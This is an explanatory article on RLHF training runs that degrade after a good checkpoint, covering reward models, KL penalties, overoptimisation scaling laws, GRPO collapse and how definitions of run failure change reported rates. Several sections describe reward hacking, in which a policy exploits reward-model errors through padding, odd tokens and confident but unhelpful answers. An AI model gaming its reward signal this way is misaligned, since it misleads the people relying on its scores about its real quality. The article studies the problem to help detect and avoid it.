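# When an RLHF run degrades after a good checkpoint: what counts as failure, and what early stopping changes

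## How one RLHF run produces many candidate models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. An algorithm then changes the language model in many small updates so that the second model scores its answers higher. Developers save copies of the language model during this process, so one run produces a series of models, and the last is often not the best.

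Suppose a training run lasts 1,200 updates and saves a copy of the model every 200, which gives six candidates. Careful readers approve of the answers from step 600 but reject those from step 1,200, which have grown long and evasive. A team that judges the run by its final model records a failure, while a team that releases the step 600 model records a success. Both reports are accurate, but they judge the run by different models. The second team's success also depends on having picked step 600 without the benefit of hindsight.

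Published results sometimes also depend on which checkpoint is scored. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can improve language models, scores two checkpoints from each agent's work, labeled "Final" and "Proxy Best". When the coding agent Claude Code ran the training, the models averaged 30.13 on science questions at Final and 33.33 at Proxy Best. The untrained starting model scored 31.94, so the trained models scored below it at Final and above it at Proxy Best. Each average covers only three runs, with standard deviations of 1.05 and 2.67, so chance could account for both differences. For another agent, Codex, the Final and Proxy Best results are identical. The experiment is not RLHF, but it has the same problem of deciding which checkpoint's score to report.

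### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, in stages. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model already follows instructions to some extent, and the later stages start from it.

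Next the contractors ranked answers that models had written, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers settles up to K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which makes 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. On these pairs the team trained a reward model: a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. For a pair in which people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the training loss is

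−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other one. A gap of 1 between two scores amounts to a prediction that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 to a prediction of 88 per cent. Only gaps carry meaning, so the zero point is a convention.

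This score, the proxy reward, stands in for true quality, meaning the verdict that careful people would reach on reading the answer. The proxy is decent on ordinary answers. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in their training data 69.6 per cent of the time. That accuracy holds for answers like those in the comparison data, but the next stage produces answers that may look quite different.

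### The objective and the update

In the last stage no person reads the answers. The language model now goes by the name of policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives probabilities to actions, which here are responses. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights. Ouyang and colleagues did this for 256,000 responses in batches of 512, which comes to 500 updates. Each update tries to raise the quantity

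J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model from supervised fine-tuning. E denotes the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y sampled from π, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over responses sampled from π, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. A response that is four times as probable as it was at the start contributes log 4, or about 1.4. The coefficient β, which the team chooses, sets the penalty per unit of KL.

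*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for diverging from the supervised model. The penalty deters the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

Projects that describe their method as RLHF with a KL penalty differ greatly in how strongly the penalty constrains the policy. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set β to zero for most of their experiments. Bai and colleagues typically saw KL values below 100. At a KL of 100, a β of 0.02 takes 2 points off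 the reward, the difference between a toss-up and an 88 per cent preference. A β of 0.001 takes off only 0.1, which has little effect.

The updates usually come from a policy-gradient method, which calculates how the weights would have to change to make a sampled response more probable. It then moves them that way if the response scored better than expected and the opposite way if it scored worse. All three projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For each token (a word or a piece of one), PPO divides its probability under the new policy by its probability before the update. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 for InstructGPT), pushing it further out no longer improves the objective.

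Clipping restrains each update relative to the most recent policy, but hundreds of permitted updates can still add up to a large change. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the run in the opening example follows that pattern, the policy at step 1,200 has about four times the KL of the policy at step 600.

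Much of the later evidence comes from two related training methods. The first is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and the sampling loop and trains the policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. As in RLHF, β controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. DPO can still over-optimise its training signal, a problem that *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tries to reduce.

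Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average, so it does not need the second network that PPO trains to estimate the expected score. Results from this kind of training can provide evidence about the instability of reinforcement learning in general, but little about the errors of a reward model trained on human preferences.

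### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A run is one execution of the procedure, from the starting model to the last update, with fixed settings and one random seed. The seed is a number that determines the run's random choices, such as the order of the data and, in RLHF, which responses the policy generates, so changing only the seed produces a different model.

Most measurements of how much models differ between seeds come from outside RLHF. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studied LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the full set of weights. With the data, settings and step count held constant, the variation between seeds was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same supervised fine-tuning could give a harmfulness score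 of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of the gap came from randomness in generating the answers.

Reinforcement learning is sometimes more consistent than this. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its training on programming problems with three seeds. At step 6,000, pass rates had standard deviations of at most 0.5 percentage points for its 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for its 7-billion-parameter models. But three seeds can easily miss rare breakdowns. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, there is a 73 per cent chance that three runs will all avoid the problem. Bai and colleagues, who did use RLHF, stopped some runs early because they had become unstable, and found smaller models harder to keep stable. Repeating runs also takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy once.

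A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step of a run. Teams save checkpoints at intervals rather than after every update, partly because they take up so much storage. A model with 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 350 gigabytes. Teams can later recover only the models they saved, so if quality peaks at step 700 and the saves fall at steps 600 and 800, the best model of the run is lost.

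The step number also doesn't always describe the weights exactly. InstructGPT kept a moving average of its weights with a decay rate of 0.992. If that average advanced once per update, it blended the weights from roughly the last 125 of the 500 updates.

The exported model can also come from a checkpoint before the end of the run. One run in *BuggyMLE* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on machine-learning engineering tasks, continued to step 200, but the team exported the checkpoint from step 150.

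### What a team can measure at each checkpoint

The training loss, which the optimiser minimises, takes no extra work to measure but is the least informative signal. *EvalStop* (2026) tested a rule that stopped RLHF jobs once their loss levelled off. The rule caught only 38.3 per cent of the jobs with reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of doing the task well. It also stopped 24.7 per cent of the healthy jobs, because loss levels off at a similar point in both kinds.

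KL also takes very little extra compute, since it needs only the probabilities that the two models give to responses the policy has already written. It measures the distance between the models, not the quality of their responses. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, notes that researchers watch KL closely because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. A modest value is weaker evidence that the model is working well, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They also warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms at a fixed KL as common practice. This is useful for seeing how much reward each algorithm obtains for a given amount of movement, but it does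 not show that the algorithms have exploited the reward model to the same degree.

Training also produces the proxy reward. Of the easily obtained signals, it looks most like a measure of quality, but it is also the one that training inflates. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparison data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the reward model that was not used to train the policies giving the lower score.

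A second reward model of this kind is one example of a held-out evaluation, meaning a test on material that training did not use. Other examples are benchmark questions and scoring by a stronger model. Each takes extra computation at every checkpoint, and how closely it tracks true quality is limited by its judge and its questions. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the data for the proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers could then track the gold model's score throughout training without paying for human labels. Because that score is itself a model's output, their curves are only indirect evidence about human approval.

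Human ratings come closest to measuring how good each snapshot is. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with pairs of snapshots from RLHF training and choose the better response at each turn, then converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system from chess. The reward model predicted significantly higher scores than the crowdworkers' choices produced. Part of the gap came from a difference in testing, because the reward model had scored single replies to conversations that other models had produced, whereas the crowdworkers conversed with the snapshots themselves.

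Human evaluation is expensive. Estimating how often people prefer a checkpoint to a fixed baseline, to within two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 2,400 independent comparisons when the true rate is near one half. Ten checkpoints would take about 24,000. Teams therefore tend to follow a run with cheaper signals and save human judgement for a few models near the end.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

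Overfitting is only one way a later checkpoint can become worse than an earlier one, though people often use the word for any such decline. A model overfits when its performance improves on the training examples but worsens on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls, because the proxy is a flawed measure of quality. Lambert says in a lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, that the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, including on validation data. His examples are wordy, confident answers that help no more than shorter ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

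Overfitting to the training prompts and overoptimisation need different checks. Running the policy on fresh prompts and scoring the outputs with the same reward model can expose overfitting. It will not expose overoptimisation, because the reward model's errors raise the new scores too, so a team needs a different judge to detect it.

A model can improve even as one measure of it worsens. During supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting on validation loss after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both the reward-model score and the human ratings. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have kept a model that people rated lower.

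In RLHF, one of these problems can also worsen the other. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model quickly overfitted when trained for several passes over the comparisons, and a reward model that has memorised its data gives the policy more errors to exploit. The split-data experiment of Bai and colleagues detects such errors because a quirk that one reward model learned from its half of the comparisons may not appear in the other model. It can miss an error that both halves share. For example, if the crowdworkers tend to favour confident answers over correct ones, both reward models will learn that bias, and both scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

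## Why quality rises and then falls within a run

Early in an RLHF run, the policy mostly moves towards answers that people and the reward model both rate highly. Later it produces answers unlike those in the comparison data, and further training favours the ones that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure both phases carefully, using the gold reward model in place of human judges.

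The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team held out 10 per cent of these pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. PPO then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, without a KL penalty. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

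A short formula fits the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL

R is the policy's average gold score, measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, with the starting model's average set to zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient α reflects how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and β reflects how quickly that gain shrinks. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and its data.

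Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on their data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. They did make a successful forecast for best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it remained accurate up to n = 60,000.

### Where the peak lies and how wide it is

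The peak is where the slope of the curve, α − β ln d − β, equals zero. That happens when ln d = α/β − 1, so the best distance is

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that distance, α − β ln d* equals β, so the peak height is R* = βd*. Past the peak, the score falls, returning to the starting model's level when α = β ln d. The distance is then e (about 2.72) times the peak distance, and the KL is about 7.4 times the peak KL.

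With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values invented for illustration, the peak comes at d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL of about 20. The policy there scores 1.8 standard deviations above the starting model. If training continues to a KL of about 148, the policy loses the whole gain.

Measuring distance as a multiple of the best distance, x = d/d*, removes both coefficients:

R/R* = x(1 − ln x)

Every run that follows the formula therefore has a gain curve of the same shape, differing only in scale. The gain stays within 10 per cent of its peak from about x = 0.59 to x = 1.48, or from a KL of about 7 to 44 in the example.

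Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The table uses this to convert these distances into steps for the run in the opening example, assuming that the run peaks at step 600 and that α and β have the values above.

| Step | x | KL | Gain as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.33 | 2 | 70% |
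| 400 | 0.67 | 9 | 94% |
| 600 | 1.00 | 20 | 100% |
| 800 | 1.33 | 36 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.67 | 56 | 82% |
| 1,200 | 2.00 | 80 | 61% |

Three of the six checkpoints are within 10 per cent of the best gain, so a team would not need to find the exact peak. The last checkpoint is clearly worse than the best one but still better than the starting model. The run would have to continue to about step 1,630 to lose all of its gain.

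The formula implies this wide range of good checkpoints, but nobody observed it in that run. The curve describes the gold model's average score over many prompts, and scores on a single prompt can jump around instead of rising and then falling. The formula is probably wrong near the starting point because its slope there is infinite, so the row for step 200 is the least trustworthy. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope at that point, but it extrapolated much worse.

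The position of the peak depends heavily on the reward model. In these experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while a single value of α worked for all sizes. Because β appears in an exponent, a modest improvement in the reward model can move the peak a long way. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to about 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. The same number of steps can therefore go past the peak with one reward model and stop short of it with another.

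Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger one started with a higher score and gained less. Because only two sizes were tested, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

More comparison data also helped, but only if it was new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

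### Why more reward stops meaning more quality

Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so expected quality keeps rising with the proxy score, by 1 point for every 2.

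Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as training changes the policy. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the comparison data because most of the short ones left something out. A reward model can learn from this that length is good and keep rewarding extra length after the answers are complete, so the policy pads them. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind, outside the range of the training data, cause most of the decline and most of the β term. This is their interpretation of the curves, since they did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

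If that explanation is right, collecting new comparisons on the policy's current answers should help. The formula gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. If a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final score is βd ln k higher than with a single round, assuming α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Two rounds would then double both the peak distance and the peak gain.

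Later work suggests smaller benefits from retraining the reward model on new feedback. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an analysis by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimisation but brought less improvement with each round.

### Human raters and training without a reward model

Evidence from human raters predates the gold-model experiment. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

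Light optimisation made the labellers like the summaries more. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from the starting model, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human preference. Some of the overoptimised summaries contained the phrase "pls halp" and tripled question marks.

The people in this experiment judged separate policies, each trained with its own penalty, rather than successive checkpoints of one run. Applying the result to a single run assumes that a policy's quality depends on how far it has moved from its starting point, not on how it got there. Gao and colleagues found support for this assumption. In their setup, the gold score depended only on the KL reached, whatever the penalty, though they warned that this finding might be sensitive to training settings.

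Quality can also rise and then fall when the optimisation target is a formula rather than a learned reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference. Human preference for the summaries peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

Training on preferences without a separate reward model produces similar curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the same kind of summarisation task. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the constraint on how far a model could move from its starting point. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to the one in the dataset.

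Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. This study also followed individual runs, so it is more directly relevant to checkpoints. When the constraint was loose, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on about a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept growing, so the decline began before any comparison was repeated. The timing of the peak is approximate because each run had only four intermediate checkpoints.

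DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its training data still leave most possible answers unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first answer over the second and one favouring the reverse. A policy that always gives the third answer, which appears nowhere in the data, has as low a training loss as one that splits its choices evenly between the first two.

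Model size made more difference here than in the PPO experiments. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately, while the largest ones trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. A likely reason is that in DPO a single network both learns the preferences and generates the answers, so making it larger improves both. With PPO, the researchers could enlarge the policy without changing the reward model.

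The formula from the PPO experiments also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The quadratic, rescaled as x(2 − x), stays within 10 per cent of its peak only from x = 0.68 to x = 1.32 and returns to the starting level at x = 2. If the opening run followed this curve, only the step 600 checkpoint would be within 10 per cent of the best gain. Steps 400 and 800 would just miss, at 89 per cent, and the last checkpoint, step 1,200, would be no better than the starting model. Under the PPO formula, that last checkpoint would still have most of the best gain.

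### Newer experiments with larger judges

Recent work has used much larger gold models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained models to write stories and used a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. The training method was online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and a smaller judge picks the better answer in each pair. Online DPO is closer to RLHF than ordinary DPO is, because the training data change with the policy.

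In one run, where the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 803 Elo points under the gold judge and fell to 501 by step 460. If these ratings follow the usual chess scale, the gold judge would pick the peak version's story over the step-460 version's about 85 per cent of the time.

The choice of checkpoint also changes which judge looks better for training. The judge in that run wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and the team had trained it to match the gold judge's choices. When the same base model served as the judge without that training, the policy had a lower peak but a final rating of 542. The trained judge therefore produced the better policy at its peak but the worse one at step 460.

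Greater accuracy did not reliably prevent this kind of problem. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than verdict-only judges did. But the verdict-only judges led to policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how accurately it will judge the new stories that a policy writes to get favorable verdicts.

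Raychev and colleagues trained the gold judge on Reddit votes, and its choices matched the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of human-written stories. They did not establish that it is equally accurate on stories by heavily trained policies, so some of the fall from 803 to 501 could be the judge's own error. The best-scoring version of the policy may also be lost, because the team scored the policy every 10 steps but the surviving training script saved the weights only every 50.

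In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used an even larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, to study how far a policy can usefully move given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model. They concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their measurements.

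Because of the logarithm, improvement grows slowly with more data. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 11 per cent, ignoring the constants. Moving the policy further without more data then adds risk but no expected benefit.

This result supports the rise in quality and the existence of a limit, but it is weaker evidence for the fall. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a related method that reweights the starting model's answers, and neither produces a series of checkpoints. Their formula also levels off at the limit instead of falling.

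This rise and fall has appeared in experiments judged by people, by GPT-4 and by a 32-billion-parameter model, and in training with PPO and several forms of DPO. The most direct test would be to have people rate successive checkpoints from a single PPO run on a large recent model, but none of these experiments did that.

### Collapse is a different kind of decline

Overoptimisation and collapse need separate explanations. In overoptimisation, quality falls without a drop in the proxy reward, so a team that watches only that reward will miss the problem. In a collapse, the proxy reward drops along with quality, often within a few updates.

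Some of the best evidence on collapse comes from Song, Xu and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). They trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and verifiable rewards. There was no reward model to exploit, so overoptimisation is unlikely to explain the collapse.

The training was asynchronous, with some processors generating answers while others updated the model. The processors generating answers received new weights only every S updates, so in between, the model learned from answers generated by an older version of itself. A larger S keeps the hardware busier but makes the answers more out of date. A higher learning rate also widens the gap between the two versions, because each update changes the model more.

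Song and colleagues tried three values of S (8, 16 and 32) with four learning rates on Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They counted a run as collapsed when its average reward on training problems dropped abruptly and severely. For each model, 9 of the 12 combinations collapsed. Every combination in which S times the learning rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less stayed stable, and every one at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed.

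Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. They collapsed after 32 updates at the highest rate and after 64, 160 and 320 at progressively lower rates, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, tested at one value of S, showed the same pattern but took twice as many updates to collapse at each rate.

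Unstable runs often improved before they collapsed, so they could contain a good checkpoint. A steady rise in reward was therefore poor evidence that a run would stay stable. Lowering the learning rate sometimes stabilized training but sometimes only postponed the collapse. In runs near the boundary between stable and unstable training, the degree to which successive updates pointed in the same direction looked normal until shortly before the drop, which leaves little time to react.

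To check whether chance played a part, the team repeated the 3-billion-parameter runs at S = 32 with three random seeds for each of the four learning rates. All 12 runs collapsed, and at each learning rate the three seeds collapsed in the same batch of answers. Before the collapse, the three seeds' average rewards in each batch differed by no more than 0.02. The timing is only accurate to within 32 updates, because the answer-writing model changed only that often. The team also ran three seeds at each of four lower learning rates, and all of those runs remained stable for 500 updates.

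### What repeatable collapse means for a failure rate

If the settings determine whether a run collapses, a statement such as "30 per cent of runs collapse" describes the share of bad configurations the researchers happened to include, rather than the chance that a new run will collapse. With any given configuration, either every run will collapse or none will.

In the Llama experiments, the collapse rate depended on both learning rate and run length. Across the whole grid, 75 per cent of the combinations collapsed, including all of those at the two highest learning rates and one in three at the lowest. Run length mattered just as much, because a short run can look successful only because it stopped before it would have collapsed. If every run had ended after 50 updates, the collapse rate would have been 25 per cent. It would have been 50 per cent after 100 updates and 67 per cent after 200.

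Repeated runs of one configuration also add less information than the same number of independent runs. The 12 runs with different seeds tested four learning rates, and runs at the same learning rate had the same outcome, so they are closer to four independent observations than to 12. A margin of error that assumes 12 independent observations will be too narrow. A better report would give the collapse rate for each configuration, along with the length of the runs.

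The cause of a collapse also determines what a team should do next. If each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of collapsing, the chance that a run and its restart with a new seed both collapse is 1 per cent. If the settings cause the collapse, restarting with a new seed just wastes computing time. The team has to change the settings or keep a checkpoint from before the collapse, and it can now roughly predict when the collapse will happen.

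These results do not rule out collapses caused by chance. If each run of a stable configuration in the seed test had carried a 10 per cent risk of collapse, there would still have been a 28 per cent chance that all 12 runs survived. The agreement between seeds also comes from one model at one value of S, trained without any of the usual corrections for out-of-date answers.

RLHF adds a reward model that can be unreliable. A run that always learns from fresh answers also avoids the mismatch studied here, though it can become unstable in other ways. The boundary and timing found for the Llama models therefore should not be applied directly to RLHF. The seed test carries over more easily. A team can repeat a collapsed RLHF run with several new seeds, and if all of them collapse at about the same step, the settings are the likely cause.

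## Four ways to define a failed run

Whether a run counts as a failure depends on which of its saved checkpoints we judge and how good they have to be. The checkpoints are numbered from 1 to n in training order, and q(t) is the true quality of checkpoint t. The pass bar b is the lowest acceptable quality, so checkpoint t passes if q(t) ≥ b. The four definitions of failure differ in which checkpoints have to pass.

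- Endpoint failure: q(n) < b. The last checkpoint is below the bar.
- Best-checkpoint failure: q(t) < b for every t. No checkpoint reaches the bar.
- Selected-checkpoint failure: q(s) < b, where s is the checkpoint that a stated selection rule picks.
- Sustained failure: the run contains no w consecutive checkpoints that all pass, where the team sets the number w in advance.

Best-checkpoint failure assumes perfect knowledge of q, but in practice people can only estimate it. A selection rule uses measurements such as benchmark scores, so it can pick a bad checkpoint from a run that contains good ones.

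With w = 1, the sustained criterion is the same as the best-checkpoint one, and it gets stricter as w grows. A stricter version requires the last w checkpoints to pass, so every endpoint failure is also a sustained failure.

Suppose the run in the opening example follows the PPO curve and the bar is 90 per cent of the peak gain. The checkpoints at steps 400, 600 and 800 pass. The run is an endpoint failure but not a best-checkpoint failure, and it meets the sustained criterion for any w up to 3. If the bar drops to 60 per cent, all six checkpoints pass and the run succeeds under every definition.

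Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) set a very low bar in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, which studied supervised fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, on classification tasks. They called a run failed if its accuracy at the end of training was no better than always giving the most common answer. This is an endpoint definition, but judging a different checkpoint would probably have made little difference. In their failed runs, the training loss hardly moved from the level that guessing would give, so no earlier checkpoint was good either. The definitions give different results when a run gets good and then degrades, as RLHF runs can.

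The failure threshold also has to suit the task. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), another study of supervised fine-tuning, sets a separate threshold for each of 13 tasks, ranging from 0 to 81.22. For RLHF, one natural low threshold is the starting model's quality, since a run that ends below it has made the model worse. A team preparing a product would set a higher threshold.

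### Why the best-checkpoint rate is never the highest

If a run is a best-checkpoint failure, all its checkpoints are below the bar, including the last one and the one that the rule selects. The run is therefore also an endpoint failure and a selected-checkpoint failure. It is a sustained failure too, because a run with no passing checkpoint has no passing stretch. So over any set of runs, the best-checkpoint failure rate cannot exceed any of the other three rates.

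The proof requires the same runs, quality measure and quality threshold throughout, and the rule must choose from the same list of checkpoints. If a rule can reject every checkpoint in a run, a run rejected this way must count as a failure.

Endpoint and selected-checkpoint failure have no fixed order. Imagine a rule that always picks the first of two checkpoints. In a run that starts above the bar and ends below it, the selected checkpoint passes and the endpoint fails. In a run that starts below the bar and ends above it, the results are reversed. Over many runs,

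selected-checkpoint failures = endpoint failures − rescued runs + spoiled runs

Selection rescues a run that ends below the bar if the rule picks a passing checkpoint from it, and spoils a run that ends above the bar if the rule picks a failing one. It lowers the failure rate only if it rescues more runs than it spoils.

Spoiled runs are a realistic worry. In *EvalStop*, rules that stopped RLHF jobs after a fixed share of their planned length cut short 64.5 per cent of the healthy jobs, while a rule based on evaluation scores cut short 1.5 per cent. A job stopped early may still have produced an acceptable model, so these figures show only how often a run could have been spoiled.

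### Twenty runs under each definition

In an invented set of 20 runs, nine pass the bar and stay above it, seven pass and then fall below it, and four never pass. A selection rule picks a passing checkpoint in eight of the nine runs that stay above the bar and in five of the seven that decline.

| Runs | What happens | Endpoint failures | Best-checkpoint failures | Selected-checkpoint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
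| 9 | Pass and stay good | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Pass, then fall below the bar | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Never pass | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | All runs | 11 (55%) | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |

The rule rescues five runs and spoils one, which reduces the number of failures from 11 to 7. A worse rule might pick a passing checkpoint in only five of the nine good runs and two of the seven declining ones. It would rescue two runs and spoil four, and its failure rate of 65 per cent would be higher than the rate from always keeping the last checkpoint.

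The 35 per cent figure combines two problems. In four runs, training never produced an acceptable model, so no selection rule could have helped. In the other three, an acceptable model existed but the rule did not select it. Better evaluation could reduce the rate to 20 per cent at most, and any further reduction would require better training.

The sustained rate depends on how long the seven declining runs stayed above the bar. If three of them stayed there for the required stretch, eight runs fail and the rate is 40 per cent. If the nine good runs all meet the requirement, the rate can range from 20 to 55 per cent, depending on w.

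*Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports similarly high failure counts, with 9 to 13 failed runs out of 20 in each group of models it examined, though in supervised fine-tuning. With only 20 runs, 11 failures are compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. Even so, changing the definition of failure moves the observed rate by 35 percentage points for the same runs.

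### The case for judging the checkpoint

People use the model that a team releases, and further training does not change a checkpoint the team has already saved. If the checkpoint from step 600 gives good answers, it still gives them even if the model has degraded by step 1,200.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives a commercial example. The Copilot team trained two code-editing models with reinforcement learning and released the checkpoints from steps 690 and 590. To find them, the team scored many closely spaced checkpoints on a quick test with a maximum score of 19. All the checkpoints from the two runs scored at least 14, and each run had a series of consecutive checkpoints that scored at least 18. Both released checkpoints had the top score in their run.

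If the bar is 18, both runs succeed on the measured scores under the best-checkpoint definition, and under the sustained definition for a suitable w. The test is so short that one high score could easily be luck. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each item would score 18 or 19 about 42 per cent of the time. An unbroken series of high scores is better evidence, though neighbouring checkpoints are similar models, so their scores are not fully independent.

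The end of a run can also be an arbitrary place to judge it. *BuggyMLE* trained models on machine-learning engineering tasks in three ways, and held-out performance eventually fell in all of them. It declined during 50 extra steps after step 150 with easy tasks only, dropped sharply after step 400 with hard tasks only, and declined after step 72 of the hard stage in the run that moved from easy to hard tasks. Whether such a run ends below the bar depends partly on how long the team continues it. Length matters less if quality levels off, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as another possible result of optimising a learned reward.

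Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) also make a more general argument, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, that selection is part of the training method. They write about image classifiers that have to work on kinds of images missing from their training data. They treat choosing a checkpoint as part of model selection, along with choosing training settings, and call a method incomplete if it does not specify how to make those choices, because every selection rule assumes something about how the available data relate to the data the model will be used on later.

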